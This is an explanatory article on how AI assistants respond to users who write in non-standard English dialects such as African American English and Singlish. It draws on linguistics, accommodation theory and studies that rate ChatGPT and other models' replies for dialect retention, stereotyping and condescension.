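# How AI assistants should respond to users who write in non-standard dialects

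## Dialects, standard languages and the ways an assistant can reply

People write to AI assistants such as ChatGPT in many forms of English, including Standard American English (SAE), African American English, Indian English, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish, a language that developed in Singapore from contact between English and local languages. Linguists call each of these a variety, or dialect, meaning a systematic form of a language that a region or social group uses, with its own grammar, vocabulary and sounds. A standard variety, such as SAE, is one that schools, publishers and employers treat as correct. A non-standard variety lacks that backing, and it counts as stigmatized if studies show that people look down on it. When an assistant gets a message in a non-standard variety, it has to choose which variety to reply in.

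Suppose a tenant types, in African American English (AAE), "My heat be going out and my baby sick. What should I tell the landlord?" In Standard American English (SAE), this would be, "My heat keeps going out, and my baby is sick. What should I tell the landlord?" Two texts with the same meaning in different varieties form a matched pair.

The assistant can mirror the tenant and reply in AAE: "Tell the landlord the heat be going out, and list the dates. Say your baby sick, and ask what day somebody coming to fix it." It can ignore the variety and give the same advice in its usual SAE: "Tell the landlord that the heat keeps going out, and list the dates. Say that your baby is sick, and ask what day somebody is coming to fix it." Or it can standardize, which means changing or correcting the tenant's own words: "The correct sentence is 'My heat is going out, and my baby is sick.'" These labels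 describe only wording. An assistant that ignores the variety may still pay close attention to the person, and the person sometimes wants standardizing, as when the tenant asks for a formal letter. People also mirror each other in conversation, and linguists call this adjustment of one's speech to the listener accommodation.

The correction in that last reply contains a mistake. Seeing it takes a little AAE grammar.

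### Rules, and what a reader loses by missing them

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. It is also called African American Vernacular English, African American Language or Ebonics. Some speakers grow up with it and others learn it as a second variety, according to the *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages. AAE varies by region but has a shared core.

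One part of that core is habitual "be", an uninflected verb for things that happen repeatedly. In the APiCS Online chapter, "Sue be at the grocery store" means that Sue is often there, whether or not she is there now. So the tenant's heat fails repeatedly. "My heat is going out" describes a failure in progress, and a landlord who reads that version might restart the boiler once and consider the matter closed. AAE speakers can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a generalization about churches, but they cannot use habitual "be" this way for one particular pool, because a built-in pool is there permanently, not repeatedly.

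The tenant's other feature is the absent copula, the omission of the linking verb "be", as in "my baby sick". In *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, Labov (1969) studied recordings of adolescent groups and working-class adults in Harlem. He found that AAE can drop "is" or "are" wherever SAE can shorten it, and nowhere else. SAE allows "she's sick", so AAE allows "she sick". AAE speakers do not say "He's as nice as he says he", just as SAE speakers do not say "He's as nice as he says he's".

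Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, gives further limits on when speakers can drop forms of "be". They keep past-tense "was", "I'm", the negative "ain't" and any stressed form. They also keep habitual "be", which Green (2007), in *-ing as an Agreement Marker in African American English*, treats as a separate item from the ordinary auxiliary. An example in APiCS Online's *African American English/Uses of the habitual marker*, "She be telling people she eight", has habitual "be" in the first clause and drops "is" in the second. It means that she is always telling people she is eight. A reader who takes both for mistakes with the same verb will put "is" in both places and lose the "always".

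People can also get AAE wrong. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, announced that its teachers would recognize the variety and use it in class, and newspapers ridiculed the plan for weeks. The *Washington Post* columnist William Raspberry mocked it with an imaginary cab driver who asks, "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" Pullum points out that habitual "be" is ungrammatical there because the driver means the conversation going on at that moment; an AAE speaker would say "What you talkin' 'bout". An assistant would make the same error if it mirrored its users by adding "be" to SAE sentences.

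People who know only the standard also misread real AAE. *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* (Rickford, 1997) describes asking 25 white and 25 African American people whether the woman in the sentence "She bin married", with stress on "bin", was still married. The sentence means that she is, and has been for a long time. Twenty-three of the African Americans said she was still married, compared with only 8 of the white people. The test was small and informal, but the gap is wide. Ordinary typing makes such sentences harder to interpret because it does not show stress.

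The Singlish use of "already" can be misread in a similar way. Lim and Ansaldo's *Singlish/Aspect markers and inchoative meaning* reproduces the example "The patient eat food already", which means that the patient has started to eat. An SAE reader is likely to conclude that the meal is over. In other sentences "already" can mark completion, so readers have to rely on context. A tool that rewrote the sentence as "The patient has already eaten" would change a fact that matters to anyone timing a medicine around meals.

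A misreading would matter less with the Indian English sentence "Mohan is having two houses", which *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists among the features of that variety. Indian English extends the "-ing" form to verbs of state such as "have" and "know", so the sentence means that Mohan owns two houses. SAE mostly keeps "is having" for events, such as a party or a bad day, so a very literal reader might think the situation was temporary. Most readers would understand the sentence, but correcting it would still wrongly imply that the writer had made a mistake.

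### Slang, casual style, typing errors and learners' mistakes

A sentence that is wrong in one variety may be correct in another. A French speaker who writes "Londres" has not misspelled "London", and Pullum argues that the same reasoning applies when the two varieties are closely related and one has more prestige.

Slang is much smaller than a dialect. It is a stock of vivid, often short-lived words used with the grammar of whatever variety its users speak. Pullum writes that taking it for a language is "like confusing a sprinkle of hot sauce with a dinner". Both AAE and SAE have slang. APiCS Online suggests that the public may have come to equate AAE with slang because research in the 1960s and 1970s concentrated on adolescent males in inner cities. Software can also confuse the two. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) describes a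 "Gen Z Translator" built on ChatGPT that promises youth slang but frequently produces AAE.

Informal register is the relaxed style that speakers of any variety use among friends. Informal SAE includes "gonna" and missing capitals, and AAE also has more and less formal styles. A typing error is an accident that the writer would fix on a second look. Learners make mistakes when they try to use a form they have not yet mastered. The tenant who writes "my baby sick" may not have been trying to write "my baby is sick".

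Dialect features, typos and learners' errors can look identical in writing. "He walk to work" could be African American English (AAE) or Singlish, both of which allow a verb without "-s" there, or it could be a typo or a beginner's sentence. A program that compares the text with Standard American English finds the same missing "-s" in every case. Telling the cases apart requires seeing a pattern over many sentences and knowing something about the writer, and a short message provides little of either. Even the pattern can be inconsistent, since every AAE speaker in Labov's study sometimes dropped "is" and "are" and sometimes kept them.

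Chat models are better than a simple checker at finding these features, but some also find features that are not there. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers to two small chat models released in April 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They ran Gemini both with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. With basic instructions, fewer than a quarter of the excerpts that GPT-4.1 mini and the non-reasoning Gemini flagged for a missing "-s" were actually missing one. Training data may contribute to these errors. Developers often filter web text using lists of banned words, and Smith and colleagues note that this removes a disproportionate amount of non-standard English.

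### Standard-language ideology

Standard-language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is inherently better or more correct than the others. The concept comes from the work of James and Lesley Milroy in Britain and Rosina Lippi-Green in the United States. Lippi-Green, quoted by Fleisig and colleagues, describes the standard as an "abstracted, idealized, homogeneous spoken language" imposed from above and modeled on writing. Smith and colleagues go further and argue that no real community speaks this uniform version, though many people speak something close to SAE. Measuring speakers against this standard has consequences. For example, researchers have linked AAE to refusals of housing because a caller "sounded Black". Defenders of a common standard argue that it helps strangers understand one another and opens up schooling and public administration. Smith and colleagues reply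 that those benefits have never reached everyone equally.

One can reject the ideology without giving up the standard. In January 1997 the Linguistic Society of America unanimously resolved that AAE is systematic and rule-governed, and that acquiring Standard English has benefits. Rickford, who took part, cites a course at Aurora University, near Chicago, that taught African American students by setting AAE and SAE features side by side. After eleven weeks the students used 59 percent fewer AAE features in their standard writing, while a conventionally taught group used 8.5 percent more. This is only one course, but it suggests that correction works better when the teacher treats the student's variety as a system.

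### Understanding, equal help and the variety of the reply

An assistant's usual variety of language comes from its training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to reproduce example replies. In preference training, which follows, people choose between alternative replies. Developers may use those choices to build a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chat model to produce replies that score highly. Alternatively, they may train the chat model directly on the preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The selection of texts, the writers of the examples and the tastes of the people choosing between replies can all affect how the assistant handles dialect.

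Any reply raises three questions that need separate answers: whether the assistant understood what the user meant, whether its help was as good as a person writing the same request in SAE would have received, and which variety it wrote in. The dialect gap is the difference in accuracy or quality between the two members of a matched pair, so it concerns the second question.

In the tenant's case, the answers can easily differ. An assistant might understand that the heat fails repeatedly and give excellent advice in SAE. It might miss that the problem is recurring and explain in fluent AAE what to do in a sudden outage. Or it might understand perfectly but give the tenant less thorough or more condescending advice than it would give an SAE writer.

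De Timmerman and colleagues found that the model best at detecting AAE wrote the least of it. After the detection test, they had the models continue the same interviews, telling them roughly what the next speaker would convey but not mentioning dialect. Gemini with reasoning had been the best detector by a clear margin, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A separate classifier found at least one of five AAE features in 5.0 percent of its turns, compared with 7.1 percent for Gemini without reasoning, 7.5 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 14 percent for the real speakers in the interviews.

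The human figure comes from only 100 turns, and continuing an interview is a different task from answering a request. Detecting a feature also doesn't show that a model can interpret it correctly. Still, the result shows that a reply in SAE is poor evidence that the model failed to detect the user's AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues treat the low rate of AAE as a failure of equitable treatment, but that conclusion depends on whether AAE speakers want an assistant to answer them in AAE, which can't be determined by counting features.

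## How people adjust to each other's speech, and when it sounds condescending

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people react when someone copies their speech. This is the closest human comparison to an assistant answering in African American English (AAE). Most of this work belongs to communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles developed with colleagues in Britain and Canada. According to the theory, people make their speech more or less like a listener's partly to show what they think of that listener.

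### Moving closer, moving away and staying put

Convergence means making one's speech more like the other person's, divergence means making it less like theirs, and maintenance means not changing it. An assistant that mirrors its user's dialect is converging, and one that ignores the dialect is maintaining its own speech. Correcting the user is none of the three, because they all describe what speakers do with their own speech.

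*Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) gives two motives for converging. The first is to gain approval, since people tend to like those who resemble them. Natalé found in 1975 that speakers with a strong need for approval matched their partners' loudness and pauses more closely than others did. The second motive is mutual understanding, since people who share a vocabulary and a pace follow each other more easily.

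Divergence usually marks a boundary. In an experiment that Bourhis and Giles published in 1977, people in a Welsh class answered survey questions from a very English-sounding man. When he called Welsh "a dying language with a dismal future", they broadened their Welsh accents, and some used Welsh words in their English answers. Giles, in *A New Approach to the Dynamics of Speech*, recalls one woman who said nothing for a while and then gently conjugated Welsh verbs into the microphone. Giles, Coupland and Coupland, in *Communication, context, and consequence*, add that the verb she chose was impolite.

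Maintenance is harder to interpret, because it can express loyalty to one's own group or simply be habit. When a woman working for Bourhis stopped bilingual pedestrians in downtown Montreal and asked for directions in French, nearly half of the English speakers answered in English. She could not tell which of them meant to express group loyalty.

Speakers tend to converge toward the variety with more prestige. This is partly a matter of power, since the person who needs something does most of the adjusting. In Taiwan, salespeople converged toward customers more than customers converged toward them. A prestigious accent also gets more cooperation. In a study by Giles and Kathryn Farrar, an interviewer used either a BBC-type accent or a mild London one to ask women on a housing estate near London to fill in a questionnaire about inflation. She used the same words each time, but the women who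 heard the BBC accent wrote 49 percent more. A job applicant with a regional accent therefore has a good reason to shift toward the interviewer's speech, while the interviewer has little reason to adjust in return.

Adjusting "upward," toward the speech of a group with higher standing, can mean moving toward a non-standard dialect. In New York City, Puerto Rican and Black residents agreed that Black people had higher standing than Puerto Ricans, and Puerto Ricans picked up AAE far more often than Black New Yorkers picked up Puerto Rican speech.

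An assistant serves the user as a salesperson serves a customer, so it has a reason to move toward the user's speech. But if the user writes in AAE or Singlish, that means shifting to a less prestigious variety, and the user may wonder why anyone would do that. Such a shift can be welcome. Giles and colleagues mention a comparison of Montreal and Quebec City in which people sometimes won considerable praise for shifting toward the language of a less prestigious minority.

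AAE speakers adjust to their listeners too. Rickford and McNair-Knox (1994), in *Addressee- and Topic-Influenced Style Shift*, compared two interviews with a Californian teenager they call Foxy Boston. McNair-Knox, a Black woman Foxy already knew, conducted the first with her teenage daughter. A white graduate student Foxy did not know conducted the second. Foxy left out "is" and "are" 70 percent of the time in the first interview and 40 percent in the second. She left the "-s" off verbs such as "walks" 73 percent of the time in the first and 36 percent in the second. Her speech also shifted with the topic. Two interviews cannot separate the effect of race from that of familiarity, but they make it doubtful that an AAE speaker uses these features at one natural rate that an assistant could match. Users may also have already adjusted their messages to suit a machine.

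### Copying without a motive

Convergence may not need a social reason. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue*, attribute much of it to priming, in which hearing a word or construction makes it easier to produce, so speakers reuse it automatically. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, point out that priming and accommodation theory make different predictions. Priming predicts convergence toward every variety, whatever its prestige. Accommodation theory predicts that speakers converge toward more prestigious varieties and may choose not to converge even when they could.

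Priming alone doesn't easily explain the Welsh class, where people responded to an English accent by sounding more Welsh. But both accounts could be partly right. People may have an automatic tendency to copy others' speech, which they strengthen, suppress or reverse depending on whom they are talking to.

A language model trained only to continue text comes close to showing priming alone. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen models take over one speaker's turns in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and compared each reply with what the human speaker had said at that point. In 79 percent of the comparisons, the models reused words from the previous turn significantly more than the people did, and in 62.5 percent they matched that turn's length more closely. Models with instruction tuning, the further training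 that turns a text predictor into an assistant, generally converged less.

These measures covered style, such as length and pronouns, but not dialect, so a model that copies its user's sentence length may never adopt habitual "be". Blevins and colleagues suspect that models copy their users through a very different mechanism than humans do.

### What listeners reward

Convergence is easy to observe in Quebec, where many people speak both French and English, because a speaker either switches languages or does not. In *Towards a theory of interpersonal accommodation through language*, Giles, Taylor and Bourhis (1973) tested whether listeners think better of a speaker who seems to make more effort for them. The 80 participants, all bilingual English-Canadians, each tried to draw a harbor scene from a French-Canadian student's recorded description. The experimenter pretended to start the tape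 too early, so that participants overheard the speaker learning that his listener was bilingual and that he could use whichever language he liked. One group then heard him speak French, another a mixture of French and English, another fluent English with a French accent, and the last halting English with pauses and mistakes.

Listeners found the speaker of the halting version the most considerate and the most concerned to bridge the gap between the two communities, and more of them used French when they recorded a description for him in return. They apparently cared more about his effort than about how well he spoke. Giles counts fourteen kinds of convergence in the listeners' recordings, some without any French, such as a promise in English to speak slowly. When the speaker had kept to French, listeners mostly replied in plain English, with no apology.

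The experiment is a limited guide to dialect. The speaker was moving toward English, a prestigious language, so nobody had reason to suspect him of making fun of it.

Making an effort also helps only if listeners give the speaker credit for it. In a follow-up by Simard, Taylor and Giles, listeners responded much more warmly to convergence when they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers than when they thought the situation had forced it. They were also more forgiving of a speaker who did not converge if circumstances seemed to explain it. Giles tells of an American friend who moved to Montreal without much French. Gas station attendants were kind about it while his car had American plates. After he had to fit Quebec plates, they took him for an English Canadian and treated his use of English as an insult.

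Speakers can also converge too much. Giles and Smith (1979) played English listeners several versions of a talk in which a Canadian adapted his pronunciation, speed, content, or some combination of these to his audience. Giles reports that listeners found the speaker patronizing when he converged on all three, and preferred him when he converged only on content and speed. Giles and Smith suggested that people are comfortable with a certain level of convergence and rate a speaker lower for exceeding it. Researchers now call exceeding that level over-accommodation.

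Listeners responded well when a speaker adjusted both content and speed, but found the same speaker patronizing once pronunciation was adjusted too. Pronunciation, like dialect, identifies where a person comes from. This was one experiment on accents, and grammar in a written reply may not work the same way. But it is a reason to doubt that an assistant should match every feature of a user's writing that it can.

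### Talking down

Over-accommodation often starts with a wrong guess about the listener. Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire (1982) studied pairs of people who differed in status but initially sounded alike. The lower-status speakers sped up and made their accents more standard, while the higher-status speakers did the opposite. Their speech diverged, although each person believed they were converging, because each was adjusting to a stereotype of the other. Giles and colleagues cite similar failures by native English speakers who tried to talk like Singaporeans or Aboriginal Australians but imitated what they imagined those people sounded like.

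Older people get this treatment from their caregivers. In the early 1980s, Caporael and colleagues found that some nurses used baby talk with groups of residents in institutions, regardless of the residents' abilities. Residents who could manage on their own found it demeaning and irritating, while others with far lower abilities found it nurturing and liked it. No rule about wording alone could have separated condescending speech from kind speech, because residents reacted differently to the same words. The habit is also hard to break. Home-care assistants over-accommodated even where their training firmly discouraged it.

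People also simplify their speech for foreigners, and sometimes reject their attempts to speak the local language. Ross and Shortreed (1990) noted that learners who spoke Japanese to Japanese people sometimes got replies in English. Such a reply converges on the learner's own language, but the learner may take it to mean that Japanese is not theirs to use. An assistant could make the same mistake by answering in Nigerian Pidgin because of a user's name or location when the user had written in standard English.

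Condescension can come from people who mean well. Dupree and Fiske (2019), in *Self-presentation in interracial settings*, studied what they call the competence downshift, in which white liberals present themselves as less competent to Black people than to other white people. They first analyzed campaign speeches by white presidential candidates and found that Democrats used fewer words related to competence with minority audiences than with white ones, while Republicans did not shift significantly. However, a significant shift in one party and a nonsignificant shift in the other do not establish that the parties differ.

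The main evidence comes from five experiments with 2,157 participants. White participants chose words for an assignment, chose traits for an introduction, or wrote a short introduction of themselves to a Black or a white partner. The partner was hypothetical in four experiments, and in the fifth the participants had reason to think the partner was real. Liberals presented themselves as less competent to a Black partner than to a white one, and conservatives did not. For example, liberals might choose the word "happy" over "euphoric", according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Respect and the white liberal*.

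Dupree and Fiske describe the effect across their combined studies as small but significant. An average of one team's experiments is less convincing than a replication by another team. The experiments measured how white people presented themselves, so they don't show how often Black listeners notice or mind the difference.

Nobody in these experiments had to imitate AAE to downshift, so people can do it entirely in Standard American English (SAE). An assistant could also talk down to the tenant in SAE, and replying in a different variety would not fix that.

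### Mockery and borrowing

Some copying is hostile even when the speaker considers it a harmless joke. In *Language, Race, and White Public Space*, Hill (1998) analyzed white English speakers' use of phrases such as "no problemo", which she calls Mock Spanish. The speaker comes across as relaxed and funny, but Hill argues that the joke relies on an unflattering picture of Spanish speakers. Meanwhile, Spanish speakers face criticism for their accents and for mixing Spanish and English.

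Ronkin and Karn's *Mock Ebonics* (1999) examined web pages that parodied AAE after the Oakland school board's announcement. The parodies scattered "be" through sentences with little regard for AAE's grammar, much as William Raspberry did with his imaginary cab driver. Both works analyze what people said and wrote, not how many listeners take offense, but they explain why an AAE speaker may see an assistant's clumsy imitation as mockery, whatever its developers intended.

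Better grammar would not resolve the problem of appropriation. Smith and colleagues use this term for dominant institutions taking cultural and social value from a marginalized group's language while separating it from the people who speak it. A company that sold a chatbot with an AAE persona could profit from the same speech that still leads landlords to turn some callers away. AAE speakers might want such a chatbot and might help to build it, which would make the objection much weaker. But that depends on who controls the product, and users can't tell that from the text of a reply.

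### What a machine can match

Engineers have the best chance of meeting the conditions of accuracy and degree. A model can learn where AAE allows habitual "be", and it can use a feature no more often than its user does. But a short message contains little evidence of how the user writes, so the model has to infer the rest from what it associates with the dialect. Thakerar's speakers similarly relied on what they associated with each other's status, and their speech became less alike.

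Even a perfect match can be unwelcome. Giles and Bourhis found in 1976 that Black West Indian immigrants in a British city had come to sound so much like their white neighbors that listeners could not tell the groups apart. The neighbors heard the immigrants adopting a working-class accent that they themselves were trying to lose, and did not take it as a friendly move. Some users may feel the same way when an assistant replies in their own dialect.

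Effort is harder to see in a machine than in a person. As far as users can tell, a model writes AAE as easily as SAE, so they have no reason to give its fluent mirroring the credit that the Quebec listeners gave to halting English. They are likely to wonder why the company behind the model wants it to write this way, and may well decide that it is a sales technique. Giles acknowledges that people, too, sometimes converge to exploit someone.

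The same reasoning gives users some reason to excuse an assistant that sticks to SAE. As with the American and his American plates, there is an innocent explanation, because the assistant writes this way to everybody. That explanation would be less convincing if users saw it adapt to other people's varieties but not to theirs.

Training cannot make a model a member of a speech community. Membership matters because some groups discourage outsiders from using their language. Woolard (1989) reported that when Castilian speakers in Catalonia switched to Catalan, Catalan speakers answered in Castilian, which kept the Castilian speakers outside the group. People may not apply such rules to machines, and the little evidence available is mixed. Children have matched the loudness and response times of animated characters, but Beckner and colleagues (2016) found that participants conformed to other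 people's past-tense forms and not to those of humanoid robots. This evidence concerns whether people adjust to machines, and they might feel quite differently about a machine that adjusts to them.

One experiment did test that, using emotional tone rather than dialect. Acosta and Ward (2011) built a spoken dialogue system called Gracie, which recognized emotion in the user's voice and answered in a suitable tone. People felt significantly more rapport with Gracie than with either of two comparison systems. Anyone can sound sympathetic without belonging to a particular group, which may be why this kind of adjustment is safer for a machine.

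The right reply also depends on the setting, which can change within one chat. People expect speakers to move toward the standard dialect in formal settings such as job interviews, but the same shift can sound cold among friends. If a user asks for help with a cover letter and then jokes about the boss, an assistant that follows one policy throughout would get the tone wrong in one of its replies.

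In text, an assistant can't adjust accent, pace or gaze, but it can adjust grammar, vocabulary, length, formality and content. Content was one of the two things the Canadian speaker could safely adapt. For the tenant, adapting the content would mean giving advice about a heater that keeps failing with a sick baby in the home, in short, plain sentences if the tenant writes that way. None of this requires the assistant to write in AAE, and in a study that Smith and colleagues cite, AAE speakers preferred chatbots that used a standard variety.

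## ChatGPT's replies to ten varieties of English

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT mostly replied in a standard variety of English, but that speakers of non-standard varieties found fault with its replies. The team tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT at the time and have since been replaced. They covered Standard American English (SAE), Standard British English and eight non-standard varieties: African American English (AAE) and the English of India, Ireland, Jamaica, Kenya, Nigeria, Scotland and Singapore. They first counted dialect features in the replies, then had native speakers rate the replies.

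### What GPT-3.5 kept of each variety

For the count, Fleisig and colleagues gathered about 50 informal messages in each variety, on everyday subjects such as family news and travel tips. They told GPT-3.5 to reply to each message as its recipient, without mentioning dialect. They picked ten features of each variety from the linguistic literature. The AAE list included habitual "be", the absent copula, "ain't" and words such as "ashy". Two members of the team looked for these features in every message and reply, and agreed almost perfectly. Some totals in the table contain halves because they average the two counts.

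| Variety | Share kept | Features in messages | Features in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% | 295 | 230 |
| Standard British | 72% | 291 | 210 |
| Indian | 16% | 73 | 12 |
| Nigerian | 13% | 44 | 5.5 |
| Kenyan | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| Irish | 4% | 26 | 1 |
| African American | 3% | 63 | 2 |
| Scottish | 3% | 37 | 1 |
| Singaporean | 3% | 40 | 1 |
| Jamaican | 2% | 51 | 1 |

The AAE messages left out a form of "be" about 15 times and the "-s" on a verb about 10 times. ChatGPT's replies never did either, and the only two AAE features they contained were vocabulary, such as the word "bae".

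The 78 percent figure for SAE is not evidence that GPT-3.5 adjusted its replies to match the SAE in the messages. Most of the features on the SAE list are ordinary standard grammar, such as including the verb "is", putting "-s" on "swims" or using an adverb that ends in "-ly". Almost any paragraph of standard English has several of them, so a model that wrote identical SAE to everybody would also score high on the SAE messages and near zero on the AAE ones. To find out whether GPT-3.5 adjusted its replies, the team would have had to count SAE features in the replies to AAE messages as well.

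The British figure has the same problem, since eight of the nine British features that survived are also normal in SAE. Spelling is a better measure. About 45 percent of the British messages had distinctively British spelling, but only about 5 percent of the replies did. The share fell from 59 to 9 percent for Indian English and from 67 to 4 percent for Scottish English. Fleisig and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that British spelling is the default in most countries outside the United States. GPT-3.5 was writing American English to nearly everyone, including users of other standard varieties.

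Among the eight non-standard varieties, GPT-3.5 kept more features of those with more potential speakers. Fleisig and colleagues suggest this is because larger populations produce more text for a model to train on. They may be right, but the comparison covers only eight varieties, and they estimated the number of speakers mostly from national populations.

The messages also differed in how many easily copied words they contained. Seven of the 12 features in the replies to Indian English were words from Indian languages, such as the title "Shri" in a reply offering condolences. Repeating a person's title hardly amounts to replying in Indian English. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the Scottish messages had about 21 borrowed words, such as "Hogmanay" for New Year's Eve, and the replies had one.

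GPT-3.5 mostly ignored the sender's variety, although it sometimes standardized a word. When a Kenyan letter mentioned "nyawa-choma", the reply spelled it "nyama choma", the usual spelling of the Swahili term for grilled meat. GPT-3.5 also never added a non-standard feature that the sender had not used. Without an instruction to imitate, it did not scatter habitual "be" through its replies the way parodies of AAE do.

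### How native speakers rated the replies

For the second study, Fleisig and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. At least 11 native speakers of each variety took part. Each rater read twelve messages in their own variety, each with one reply. Six were ordinary replies from GPT-3.5, three were from GPT-3.5 with an instruction to imitate the sender, and three were from GPT-4 with the same instruction. In all, the raters scored 879 examples on nine five-point scales: stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension, formality, comprehension, naturalness, warmth, friendliness and respect.

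Raters scored GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to non-standard varieties as 19 percent more stereotyping, 25 percent more demeaning and 15 percent more condescending than its replies to the two standard varieties. They also rated the replies 9 percent worse for comprehension and 8 percent worse for naturalness. These percentages compare average ratings, not the share of replies that were bad. If replies to standard varieties averaged 1.6 for demeaning content, a score 25 percent higher would be 2.0, which is still close to "not at all".

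The averages also hide large differences between varieties. Replies to Indian and Jamaican English got the worst scores for demeaning content, and those to Jamaican and Singaporean English the worst for condescension. Replies to AAE scored no worse on stereotyping than those to the standard varieties, so the 19 percent figure does not describe what AAE speakers reported, though they did find the replies more condescending and less natural. Fleisig and colleagues wonder whether OpenAI had made a special effort with AAE, but they had no evidence of one.

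Oddly, raters also scored the replies to non-standard varieties as about 10 percent more respectful. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that participants may have perceived the standard variety itself as respectful. A reply can seem respectful on the surface and still be condescending.

Each variety had its own raters, so the groups may also have used the scales differently. If speakers of non-standard varieties gave higher numbers on every scale, their ratings for stereotyping, demeaning content, condescension and respect would all be higher, and they were. But their ratings for comprehension and naturalness should have been higher too, and those were lower. Rating habits might explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

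The comprehension scale measured raters' impressions of how fully the model had understood each message, and a fluent reply can give a good impression while missing the meaning of habitual "be". The ratings are even weaker evidence of whether the model helps speakers of different dialects equally, because most of the senders were chatting with friends or relatives and had no problem for the model to solve. We can't tell from the ratings whether the tenant with the failing heat would get worse advice.

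### What changed when the models imitated the sender

Given the instruction "Match the sender's dialect, formality, and tone," GPT-3.5 wrote replies that scored 9 percent higher for stereotyping, 6 percent lower for comprehension and 14 percent lower for formality than its ordinary replies. No other ratings changed significantly, including those for warmth, friendliness and naturalness.

Raters scored GPT-4's imitations 10 percent higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 6 percent higher for both warmth and friendliness. They also thought GPT-4 understood the messages better in its imitations than GPT-3.5 did in its ordinary replies. But they scored GPT-4's imitations 18 percent higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean wrote that "the super exaggerated Singlish in one of the responses was slightly cringeworthy". Other raters enjoyed the exercise, including a Nigerian who was "glad chatgpt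 is almost thinking and responding like people like me".

Models also exaggerated AAE when researchers asked for it outright. In *Vernacular?*, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024) told five models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, to answer questions in "African-American English only". The models repeatedly wrote "aight" for "alright", "fo sho" for "sure", "dey" for "they" and "nothin'" for "nothing". These spellings imitate an accent and involve none of the grammar that makes AAE a separate variety.

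Aich and colleagues also gave the models transcripts of Black speakers from YouTube to learn from, and the stereotypes persisted even when the transcripts contained none. The questions may have made the stereotyping worse, since they covered the police, marijuana, racism, affirmative action and Black Lives Matter, subjects on which a model has probably absorbed many stereotypes. Everyday requests, such as asking for help with a boiler, might produce fewer.

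Speakers of standard varieties also rated GPT-4's imitations worse than GPT-3.5's. Stereotyping scores rose by 39 percent for the standard varieties and 14 percent for the others, while scores for demeaning content rose by 25 percent and 1 percent. The gap between the two groups narrowed because the standard group's ratings worsened more. Over-accommodation, in which a model that can imitate a user's style exaggerates it, seems to explain this better than low regard for stigmatized dialects does. The consequences are still unequal, because SAE speakers aren't denied housing over how they talk.

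The instruction covered dialect, formality and tone at once, so the extra stereotyping might come from forced friendliness as much as from dialect. Fleisig and colleagues also did not collect ratings of GPT-4 replies written without this instruction, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's stereotyping came from imitation.

### Letters, tweets and Reddit posts

The comparison between standard and non-standard varieties has a more basic weakness because the messages came from different sources. The SAE and British messages were Reddit posts from forums about American and British cities. The AAE messages came from a research collection of tweets, and the Singaporean ones were text messages. For most of the other varieties, Fleisig and colleagues used personal letters.

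The messages differed in type as well as dialect, since some were Reddit posts written for strangers and others were personal letters. In one example from the rating survey, the model answered a Jamaican letter full of family news by saying that Mama was "doing alright" and assuring the sender that other relatives, whom it listed by name, were all well. It had no way of knowing any of this. A rater could reasonably find such a reply unnatural or suspect that the model had misunderstood, but the same could happen with a family letter in SAE. Matched pairs would separate the effect of dialect from that of message type, but this study had none.

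The raters may not have been typical either. Prolific recruits mainly in wealthy countries, and most of its members lived in Europe and North America. Many raters of replies to Nigerian or Singaporean English were therefore living abroad. This may have made them more alert to stereotypes about their speech, or less used to hearing it. Fleisig and colleagues did remove 14 people who did not know the variety well enough, for example because they had not grown up around it.

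These problems weaken the findings about imitation much less. For those findings, the same people rated replies to messages from the same sources, with and without the instruction, so neither the letters nor the raters' habits can easily account for the rise in stereotyping. The feature counts are also fairly reliable, since they did not depend on anyone's opinion of the replies. The gaps of 19, 25 and 15 percent are the least reliable of the main results, although they are the ones in the paper's abstract.

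### Newer models and recorded AAE conversations

In 2026, De Timmerman and colleagues used recorded conversation instead of letters and posts. Their 100 excerpts come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of interviews with AAE speakers. They used only interviews by Black interviewers who had a close relationship with the speaker, because AAE speakers may shift toward the standard with strangers, as Foxy Boston did. Each excerpt had five turns. The two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the sixth turn 50 times, which produced 15,000 turns across the three setups.

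The models used AAE features about a third to a half as often as the people they were standing in for. They left out a form of "be" in 2 to 3 percent of turns, compared with 6 percent for the people. They used "is" or "was" with a plural subject, as in "what they was doing", in about 2 percent, compared with 5 percent. Habitual "be" was almost absent from the models' turns, but it was just as rare in the 100 human turns, so this doesn't show that the models avoided it.

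The task should have favored AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues described it as continuing a transcript and didn't mention a chatbot, because they thought a chat setting might bring out the style that developers train into their assistants. The model was writing the words of a participant in an AAE conversation, so it had more reason to use the dialect than an assistant speaking for itself would. The shortfall probably wasn't caused by a failure to notice the dialect, since Gemini with reasoning, which detected AAE best, used the fewest AAE features.

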